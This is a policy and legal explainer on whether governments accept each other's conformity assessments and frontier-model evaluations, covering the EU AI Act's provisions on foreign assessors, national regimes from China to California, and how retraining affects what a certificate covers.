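# Mutual recognition of AI conformity assessments, and what retraining does to a certificate

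## What is a conformity assessment, and what does it mean to recognise a foreign one?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators have long used it for goods such as toys, machinery and radios, and the European Union's AI Act extends it to certain uses of artificial intelligence. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept each other's assessment results, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the same tests for every market.

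Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Its definitions are broad. A requirement may be a precise emission limit or a general expectation of safety, and the "object" being assessed may be a product, process, person or organisation. An assessment can also end with a finding that the object does not meet the requirements.

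### Three kinds of assessor, and the chain behind a certificate

In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product and issues a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does the checking under the maker's control. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product checks it, as when a car company audits a brake supplier. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. Only a third-party assessor's statement counts as certification.

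The value of a certificate depends on a chain of other things. For a Wi-Fi router, the chain begins with a legal requirement, for instance that the router must not interfere with other radio equipment. That requirement is too vague to measure, so a technical standard supplies limits and a measuring method. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal requirements. The provider must still comply with those requirements, but it no longer has to justify a method of its own in detail.

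A laboratory then tests the router. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, and the result may be only a table of measurements. Someone must still review the results, decide whether they show that the router meets the requirement and, if they do, issue a statement saying so. This last step is called attestation, and it produces the certificate. The statement gives assurance only within its scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers.

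Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. The final step is market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale and can demand the technical file that supports a maker's claims. ISO/IEC use "surveillance" more narrowly to mean the repeated assessment that keeps a certificate valid. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

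### Four ways to treat a foreign assessment

Trade officials and commentators often use "mutual recognition" loosely, for at least four different arrangements.

A country may accept foreign test results, or it may go further and accept foreign certificates. American agreements on telecommunications equipment handle these in separate phases. According to *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment*, from the US standards institute NIST, Phase I covers reports from recognised laboratories and Phase II covers certifications from recognised certification bodies. The importing side's technical requirements apply in both phases, so a German laboratory testing a router for the American market measures it against American limits.

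Mutual recognition agreements are more limited than their name suggests. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a working paper for the OECD, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) stress that such agreements recognise only the technical competence of foreign bodies. The importing country keeps all its safety objectives and need not change its procedures. They counted more than 130 such agreements.

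Treating foreign rules as equivalent goes much further. Each country keeps its own rules but accepts that the other's produce the same or similar results, so a product that is lawful in one may enter the other. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic integration.

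Harmonisation, which means adopting identical rules, is different again. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2013), from a transatlantic forum of consumer groups, treats harmonisation and equivalence as ways of bringing regulation closer, and mutual recognition as a form of cooperation that can build on either or neither. Identical rules therefore do not by themselves end duplicate testing, since two countries with the same rulebook can each require testing by their own laboratories. The EU avoids duplicate testing among its members because they share a system of accreditation as well as rules.

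The table shows what each arrangement would save a German manufacturer that already sells its router at home and now wants to sell it in the United States.

| Arrangement | Rules the router must meet | What the manufacturer saves |
|---|---|---|
| US accepts German test results | EU and US | Testing in an American laboratory; an American body still reviews the report and decides on certification |
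| US accepts German certificates | EU and US | Both testing and certification in the United States |
| US treats EU rules as equivalent | EU only | Tests against American limits and any redesign to meet them |
| EU and US adopt identical rules | One common set | A separate American design; a second test only if the US also accepts German results |

The arrangement in the second row exists. Bundesnetzagentur's *Tasks of conformity assessment bodies (CABs) in connection with Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a page from the German telecoms regulator, describes how a body recognised in Germany can issue approvals that are legally valid in the United States. In the other direction, a certificate may not be needed. According to NIST (2015), a radio manufacturer that applies the EU's harmonised standards in full need not involve a notified body, the EU's term for an outside assessor designated by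 a member state. An American manufacturer may thus sell in Europe on its own declaration, in which case there is no third-party certificate to recognise.

Recognition can also be one-sided. Until 2015, the FCC, the American communications regulator, allowed testing and certification only in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement (FCC, 2026). It then allowed other countries too. By 2025, laboratories in China, which has no such agreement, were testing 82 per cent of electronics for the American market, against about 4 per cent tested in the United States. The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) attributes these figures to the FCC's chair. On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to recognise, from December 2028, only laboratories in the United States or in "Reciprocal Economies", those with an agreement that gives American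 laboratories comparable treatment.

Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that the FCC sees a reciprocal arrangement as a chance to assess the partner's oversight and enforcement. The FCC did not consider accreditation of the individual laboratory sufficient. Its chair also objected that laboratories see confidential product information months before launch, which would be at least as serious a concern for an unreleased AI model. Devices already approved keep their approval, and Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) notes that they will not need retesting if their laboratory loses recognition under the new rules.

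### What an assessor of AI can examine

An AI conformity assessment can cover an organisation, a system or a model, and an assurance about one does not carry over to the others.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which the organisation governs its work on AI. A certification body audits these arrangements and issues the certificate; ISO does not certify anyone itself, according to its *Conformity assessment*. The certificate is useful evidence that a company has a process for finding and handling risks, but it does not certify any of the company's products. It contains no finding that a given chatbot is accurate, that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, or that its safeguards hold. Because the certificate covers the management system, it can remain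 valid when the company replaces one model with a very different one.

An AI system with a stated use is more like the router. A hospital's diagnostic tool or an employer's program for sorting job applications has a known setting and people its errors would harm, so an assessor can ask how many errors are too many. The answer depends on the sector. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and they want general standards to provide the methods and sectoral standards the thresholds. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, carried out by the provider or a notified body depending on the case. Article 39 of the Act allows for assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU.

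A general-purpose model has no single use to judge it against. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and other companies build it into products its developer has never seen. It is also unclear where the model ends and the system around it begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) gathered definitions from academic papers and from regulatory and standards documents, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

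The distinction between a model and an application built on it can affect who is held at fault in court. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese AlienChat case, in which an application produced obscene material. The court held the application's developer at fault, not the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. An assessor also has to separate the model's behaviour from the application's, but before anything has gone wrong. Tests of the model alone may reveal little about an application built on it, and tests of the application may mostly measure its filters.

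### Why a frontier evaluation is usually a report

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation of one is a set of tests of what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is testing, and evaluators usually don't go on to judge whether the model meets a requirement. Testing determines a characteristic of the model, for example that it completes 40 of 100 simulated computer intrusions. That result becomes a pass or a fail only when someone has stated how many successes are acceptable, and for most dangerous capabilities no law sets that number. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it sets no score a model must achieve. Developers write thresholds into their own safety policies, and these differ from company to company.

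The gap also has technical causes. A certificate requires a method that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a model can give different outputs to the same input, that small changes in test data can cause large drops in performance, and that harmful behaviour may appear only with particular combinations of prompts and tools. They conclude that assessors need families of tests and adversarial probing, which are hard to reduce to a single threshold. Failure to elicit a dangerous capability is also weaker evidence that the model lacks it than it looks, because a more skilled or persistent tester might have succeeded.

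Public institutes that test frontier models fit awkwardly into the scheme for another reason. ISO/IEC treat regulators acting for consumers and the public as having a user interest, so an institute that tests a model on the public's behalf arguably carries out a second-party assessment. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first party's statement is called a declaration and a third party's is called certification, but there is no term for a second party's statement.

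Correia de Brito and colleagues describe mutual recognition agreements between governments as covering regulated products for which the law requires some third-party assessment before sale. The AI Act gives notified bodies no such role for general-purpose models, so the EU has no certificate of this kind to offer its partners or to accept from them. A foreign authority could still accept an evaluation report, much as authorities accept test reports under Phase I. But a Phase I laboratory tests to the importing country's requirements. If that country has stated none, its authority must draw its own conclusion from the findings, so it needs to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, with what tools and prompts, and how many attempts the model had.

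One advantage of reports over certificates is that countries can use the same report even when their requirements differ. For example, two countries with different limits on radio emissions can both use the same measurement if they trust the method. Two governments with different tolerances for AI risk could in principle do the same.

### An object that changes

A router's certificate covers units built to the same design, and the hardware changes little after the laboratory tests it. An AI model is more likely to change, because its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer may give an evaluator one checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, then continue training and release another. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data, to give it a new skill, tone or specialism. The developer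 can do this, as can a customer or, if the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm. Some are in the model's weights, such as a trained refusal of certain requests, and further training can alter them. Others are outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a company can change or remove them without changing the weights. An assessment therefore needs to identify the certified version, which is the exact model or system the assessor examined, including its safeguards and settings.

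Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is not enough, but that repeating the full evaluation after every update can cost too much. Standards would have to specify which changes need only monitoring and which need a formal reassessment. For high-risk systems, the AI Act draws a legal line at "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

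The rest of the subject depends on whether an assessment made in one jurisdiction holds in another, and whether it still holds once the model has changed. These questions soon overlap. If one government accepts another's report on a checkpoint in March and the developer fine-tunes the model in April, the accepting government may be relying on findings about a version that its citizens no longer use.

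## Does EU law accept assessments of high-risk AI systems made outside the EU?

For most high-risk AI systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so where it takes place makes no legal difference. When the AI Act requires an outside assessor, it must be a notified body in the EU or a body from a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU. No agreement covering the AI Act appears to exist yet.

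The AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A Canadian company that wants to sell emotion recognition software in Germany must therefore show that the software meets EU requirements. The company might well prefer to hire an assessor in Toronto.

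### What Article 39 would require of a foreign assessor

Article 39, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, allows bodies established under the law of a third country to do the work of notified bodies on two conditions. The country must have concluded an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left Article 39 unchanged.

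The Toronto body would examine the software against EU requirements. A certificate it issued under Canadian rules would have no effect in Germany. Article 39 follows the usual pattern of mutual recognition agreements in this respect.

An agreement would not automatically entitle a foreign body to start work, because Article 39 provides only that such bodies "may be authorised". It also doesn't name the authority that would authorise them. Inside the EU, a national notifying authority assesses a body and notifies it to the Commission and the other member states. An agreement with Canada would have to specify who would assess and authorise a body in Toronto.

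*Recital 127*, part of the Act's preamble and published on the European Commission's website, states that the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for recognition and in particular pursue agreements with third countries. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and this one sets no deadline and lists no countries. It is also slightly stricter than Article 39, because it requires foreign bodies to meet the Act's requirements, while Article 39 also accepts equivalent compliance.

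That alternative matters because a foreign body cannot meet every requirement of Article 31. The article's first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, requires a notified body to be established under the national law of a member state. Most of the other requirements are easier to meet from abroad. The body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, and it must not do consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It needs liability insurance, confidentiality procedures and permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI system and data. It must also coordinate with other notified bodies, which an agreement would have to arrange.

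Accreditation could supply much of the evidence that an assessment body is competent. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European network of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for product certifiers, for bodies that carry out the Act's own outside assessment procedure. The preference is not binding, but a Canadian accreditor could apply the same standard to the Toronto body, which would give negotiators a common starting point.

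Once authorised, the body would examine the provider's quality management system (its arrangements for designing, developing and testing AI systems) and the technical documentation of the particular system, under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. The quality management system remains under surveillance afterwards, so the agreement would also have to support continuing supervision from Toronto.

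### How far world trade law obliges the EU to accept foreign results

Recital 127 of the AI Act cites the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which aims to prevent product rules and testing from obstructing trade unnecessarily. Article 6 of the agreement requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. The importing member may first want to consult on the competence of the foreign bodies, and it must take accreditation against international standards into account as a sign of competence.

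The language on recognition agreements is weaker. Article 6 encourages members to negotiate these agreements when another member asks, but does not oblige them to conclude one. It also encourages members to let foreign bodies take part in their assessment procedures on terms no less favourable than those for domestic bodies.

Canada could still argue that the EU, by always demanding an agreement, rejects some results it could accept. The EU could answer that it has no other reliable way to judge bodies it does not supervise. The treaty also may not cover some AI systems, because it applies to trade in goods and it is unsettled whether software supplied over the internet counts as a good.

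### Why the EU's existing agreements do not fill the gap

The EU has recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, among others. They are organised by sector and specify the products or laws they cover. The agreement with the United States has worked much better in some sectors than in others. These six agreements all predate the AI Act, and none appears to have gained a chapter on it.

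If an existing chapter of a mutual recognition agreement lets a foreign body assess a product for the EU market, that does not by itself let the body assess a high-risk AI system in the product. When the manufacturer adds an AI safety component, the AI Act's requirements become part of the ordinary product assessment. But the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), adds an annex under which only bodies designated under the AI Act may assess high-risk AI systems, and only the types of system their designation covers.

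The Omnibus makes a transitional exception for bodies that member states have already notified under other product laws. During that notification, these bodies must have shown that they meet Article 31's rules on independence and competence, including knowledge of AI. A foreign body working under a decades-old chapter of a mutual recognition agreement is unlikely to have passed such a check, so the safer reading is that the agreement would need amending.

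The router in the previous section may not face this problem. Under the Omnibus, a product that needs outside assessment solely because of radio or electromagnetic interference, with no effect on health or safety, does not make the AI inside it high-risk. Recognition agreements are most familiar for telecommunications equipment, so the change excludes some of the products they could most easily have covered.

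### Foreign laboratories as subcontractors

A Canadian laboratory may be able to help assess high-risk AI systems without an agreement between governments, by working for a notified body in the EU. Under Article 33, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting* reproduces, a notified body may give specific tasks to a subcontractor or subsidiary if the provider agrees. The notified body must inform its national authority and take full responsibility for the work.

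Article 33 does not specify where a subcontractor or subsidiary must be located, but it does require them to meet Article 31. Read literally, this means they must be established in a member state, which would exclude every foreign laboratory. But Article 31 imposes that requirement on the notified body itself, and one can reasonably argue that it does not extend to the body's subcontractors and subsidiaries.

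If that argument is right, a notified body in Munich could have the Toronto laboratory test the emotion recognition software and then decide for itself whether to issue a certificate. This is closer to accepting foreign test results than to accepting foreign certificates. The Canadian company might not have to send its system or staff to Europe, but it would still have to apply to the Munich body.

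### How little there is to recognise

Under the Act, providers assess many high-risk AI systems themselves. Annex III lists eight areas of use that can make a system high-risk, and only the first, biometrics, can involve an outside assessment by a notified body. For the other seven, the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 43* page is internal control, in which the provider checks its own system. These seven areas include many of the best-known high-risk uses, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring, which the Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as examples.

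A Korean company can assess its CV-sorting software in Seoul and declare that it meets EU requirements, without any recognition agreement. European authorities can inspect the system later, but before it is sold they rely on the company's own declaration.

The legislators justified this choice by citing product certifiers' limited experience with risks of this kind. *Recital 125*, on the European Commission's website, describes the limit as appropriate "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

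| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | What an agreement under Article 39 could add | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | A foreign body, if the provider wants outside assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for which these are missing, or which follows them only in part | A notified body | A foreign body | 2 December 2027 |
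| System in the other seven areas of Annex III, such as education or employment | The provider | Nothing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | A foreign body, where the law requires or the manufacturer chooses one | 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics here means remote identification, categorising people by their physical characteristics, and emotion recognition. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A foreign certifier would then have no role, even under a mutual recognition agreement.

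Harmonised standards would make it easier for assessors in Toronto and Munich to trust each other's work, because both would have the same detailed criteria. But the standards would also make recognition less necessary for biometric systems, because a provider that follows them in full no longer needs an outside assessor.

Jacobs and colleagues found wide variation among regulated products. AI in a product becomes high-risk by this route only if the relevant product law already requires third-party assessment. AI in most custom-made medical devices is therefore not classed as high-risk, even though some of these devices belong to classes that normally require such assessment. Jacobs and colleagues also criticised several product procedures for not requiring an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures.

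This second criticism predates the Omnibus, which seems to answer it. The revised Article 43 in the Official Journal of the European Union adds an assessment of the quality management system for these products. A recognition agreement would therefore have to cover both the company audit and the product examination. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this group. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

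### Standards and assessors are late

Even in the narrow area where the EU could recognise foreign bodies, many of the standards they would need are unfinished. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), by May 2026 European standards bodies had released drafts of three planned standards for public comment, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation, and none yet gave providers a presumption of conformity.

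*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a small trial that used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an emotion recognition system modelled on one from an art installation. The first version failed because its data included too little information on race and age to test for fairness. By the researchers' own assessment, an improved version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The researchers concluded that meeting these criteria could not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue was no substitute for harmonised standards. Under Article 43, a company selling such a system would also need a notified body to assess it if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications were available.

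The Omnibus postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. The legislators also blamed delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment. The rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. AI systems on the market before the new dates can generally stay there without an assessment unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

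Notified bodies are at an early stage too. Since 27 July 2026, authorities have had to describe each body's competence using a list of codes for product types, biometric uses and AI technologies. Bodies already working under other product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The preamble to the Omnibus describes their transitional power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the rules for products apply, but the amended Article 43 sets only the deadline for seeking designation. The EU will have little basis for judging foreign assessors until it has more experience of designating its own.

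The EU could use the delay to negotiate and conclude an agreement before the first mandatory assessments. The delay applies to the classification of high-risk systems, their requirements and the duties of companies, but not to Article 39, which is in a part of the Act that already applies.

### Why Article 39 does not reach frontier models

Article 39 allows foreign bodies to carry out only "the activities of notified bodies", which concern high-risk AI systems. Frontier models fall under a separate chapter of the Act. That chapter requires no conformity assessment, and the Commission enforces it itself.

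A frontier model may still be part of a system that needs assessment. One of the new codes covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models, so a notified body can hold a designation for that technology. The company selling the system must have a written agreement with the model's supplier to get the information and technical access it needs.

If a biometric system built on its developer's own general-purpose model needs outside assessment, responsibility generally passes to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The Commission then entrusts the assessment to a notified body "designated in accordance with this Regulation". It is unclear whether a foreign body authorised under Article 39 would qualify.

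With an agreement in place, the Toronto body could certify emotion recognition software that another company built on a frontier model. Neither it nor a notified body in Munich could certify the model itself under the AI Act.

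## Does any jurisdiction accept another's evaluation of a frontier model today?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to be legally bound to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. Several governments voluntarily read foreign evaluations and act on them, but a foreign report does not exempt a developer from domestic legal duties.

Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examines a new American model in March. It reports that the model can carry out some cyberattacks and that its safeguards block most requests for help with them. The table shows who evaluates such a model in each jurisdiction and what standing the British report would have there.

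| Jurisdiction or law | Who evaluates the model | Against what | Would the British report count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer must; outside evaluators must too, with exceptions, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice; the Commission may | Systemic risks, with limits that the developer proposes | As evidence for the Commission to weigh |
| UK | The AI Security Institute may, if the developer agrees | No legal requirement | It is the domestic evaluation, but it satisfies no legal duty |
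| US (federal) | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may, if the developer agrees | No legal requirement | As information only |
| China | The provider of a public service must, before launch | Mainly rules on content and data | No known clause accepts it |
| Japan | The developer or the national institute may | Voluntary guidelines | As information only |
| South Korea | The developer of a very large system must | Risks over the system's life, with no pass mark | No known clause accepts it |
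| Singapore | The developer may, with tools the government offers | Voluntary frameworks | As information only |
| California, SB 53 | The developer must | Its own published safety framework | The developer may cite it in its own report |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (as introduced) | Private certifiers chosen by the state (SB 813); auditors on a state register (AB 1405) | Certifiers' own plans (SB 813); no test for models (AB 1405) | Not by itself |
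| New York, RAISE Act | The developer must | Its own published safety framework | No known clause accepts it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, with an outside auditor | Mainly the developer's own commitments | No known clause accepts it |

### In the EU, a foreign report is evidence

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also document its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not specify where this work must happen, so a Californian company can run the tests in California, just as a Korean company can assess its own CV-sorting software in Seoul.

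The Act does not require the developer to use outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes outside evaluation as something the Act recommends. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements, goes further. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

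Under the Code, an evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. It does not have to be established in a member state, as Article 31 requires of the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, could therefore do the work, and so in principle could a foreign government's institute.

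The Code is open in this way because less depends on the evaluator, which issues no certificate. The evaluator supplies findings, the developer includes them in a report to the AI Office, and the Office reaches its own conclusion. The developer in the example could attach the British report, and the Office could find it thorough, too narrow or out of date.

Companies that do not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, can instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55 for the Commission to assess. A developer could try to argue that it had met a foreign regime's requirements and that these were as demanding as the EU's. The article does not oblige the Commission to agree, and acceptance for one model would not entitle another developer to the same decision.

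The Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92. It may do so to judge compliance when the information it has obtained is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. An expert from outside the EU might be eligible but would be working for the Commission, so the result would still be an EU evaluation. Article 92 has no exception for a model that a foreign institute has already tested.

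Because the Commission enforces these rules itself, only the EU could decide to accept foreign evaluations of frontier models, not individual member states such as France or Finland.

### Public institutes with no power to approve a model

The British and American institutes test models by voluntary agreement with developers. The UK's institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release, according to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, but it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. CEPA adds that since June 2026 the US has run a classified benchmarking process whose results most foreign governments presumably cannot read.

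Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring a frontier model to pass an evaluation before release, so mutual recognition would not spare developers any compulsory test. An American official can use the British report or, if they doubt it, ask CAISI to run its own tests. The developer has no legal ground to object to the duplication.

### Four Asian approaches

China has the most clearly defined test of the countries in the table, but it covers mostly different risks from the British report on cyberattacks. Under rules in force since 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Technical guidance from 2024 set numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable when judged against a list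 of risks that includes political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Even if a Chinese regulator fully trusted the British report, it would need other evidence for most of this assessment.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. Another clause lets a company with a "high-impact" system, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, satisfy some duties through equivalent steps under other legislation. That clause seems to be meant for Korea's own sectoral laws, such as those on medical devices, and it does not cover the separate duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

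Japan's AI law promotes development and does not require models to be evaluated. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which reads like a machine translation, reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted more technical exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. If that is accurate, Japan wants to share evidence without committing to a common decision.

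Singapore relies on voluntary testing. In 2023, its government published a "crosswalk" with the US standards institute NIST, matching the items in Singapore's testing framework to those in NIST's guidance on AI risk. A company that has followed one can see what it has already covered in the other, which saves work. The crosswalk is also useful preparation for recognition, but neither government promised to treat one framework as fulfilling the other.

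### The American states mostly ask developers to assess themselves

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they take account of national and international standards. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could mention the British report in this summary, and California would treat it as part of the developer's own account.

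SB 53 also has the clearest clause accepting another regime. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting serious safety incidents are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then report incidents under the federal rules instead. The clause covers only incident reports under federal rules, not foreign evaluations, but it does show that the legislators knew how to write such a provision when they wanted one.

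New York amended its RAISE Act to closely resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A developer can probably use much of the same text for both states, but neither state appears to treat compliance with the other's law as compliance with its own.

Two other Californian proposals from 2025 dealt with the assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate a defence in certain lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and independence. Both resemble parts of the chain behind an ordinary certificate. A foreign body might conceivably have applied for either role, but a foreign government's report would not have counted unless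 California had approved its author.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require third-party evaluations and set how extensive they must be. NPR added that no such laws existed. Illinois' SB 315 seems to come closest, since it provides for independent audits of large developers. But an auditor may confirm that a company ran every test it promised without testing the model itself. If the company promised too little, a clean audit would give a foreign government little reassurance about the model.

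### What governments and companies promised in late 2026

Three commitments from the autumn of 2026 are relevant to recognition. Only one applies the word "recognition" to AI practices, and none applies it to evaluation results.

Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, announced the renewal of a partnership that dates from 2024. The joint text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, includes work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". The two governments want to recognise practices, such as a way of protecting a model's weights from theft, but they have not agreed that Canada will accept the British institute's findings. On evaluations, they promise to exchange information about methods regularly and to explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

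The partnership may still matter later, because officials who have agreed on standards and worked in each other's institutes can more easily trust each other's reports. It also provides for sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence network, so Canada might learn things from the British institute that no published report contains. However, it could not easily show that evidence to a company that challenged its decision.

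A month later the UK made a looser arrangement with Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing and to promote "interoperable" international governance.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in Washington on 29 September. NPR reported that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An American auditor's report could eventually become the document that foreign governments ask to see, depending on who the auditor is and what it checks.

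*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has the newest information on the accord. It quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place before the standards. The quoted text does not mention foreign auditors or the use of the results abroad.

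Independence could also be a difficulty. Anthropic separately announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access to the company. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. A notified body with such a relationship would struggle to meet Article 31 of the AI Act, and a European official might reasonably apply the same test to an evaluator whose report came from America.

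The Paris call for AI safety and security, agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron, has the widest membership of the three. Its full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. A regulator in Ottawa could then compare British and French reports without working out how each institute organised its results.

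The call contains no clause on mutual recognition. The closest it comes is a promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which leaves each government to decide which standards to recognise. Developers also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. These conditions are broad enough that a developer could easily justify refusing a particular evaluator.

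Sources disagree about which countries signed. The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit both list the same countries except Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight governments that attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It may therefore include governments that took part without signing, or some may have signed after the first reports. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan among the initial supporters, which favours the second explanation for Japan.

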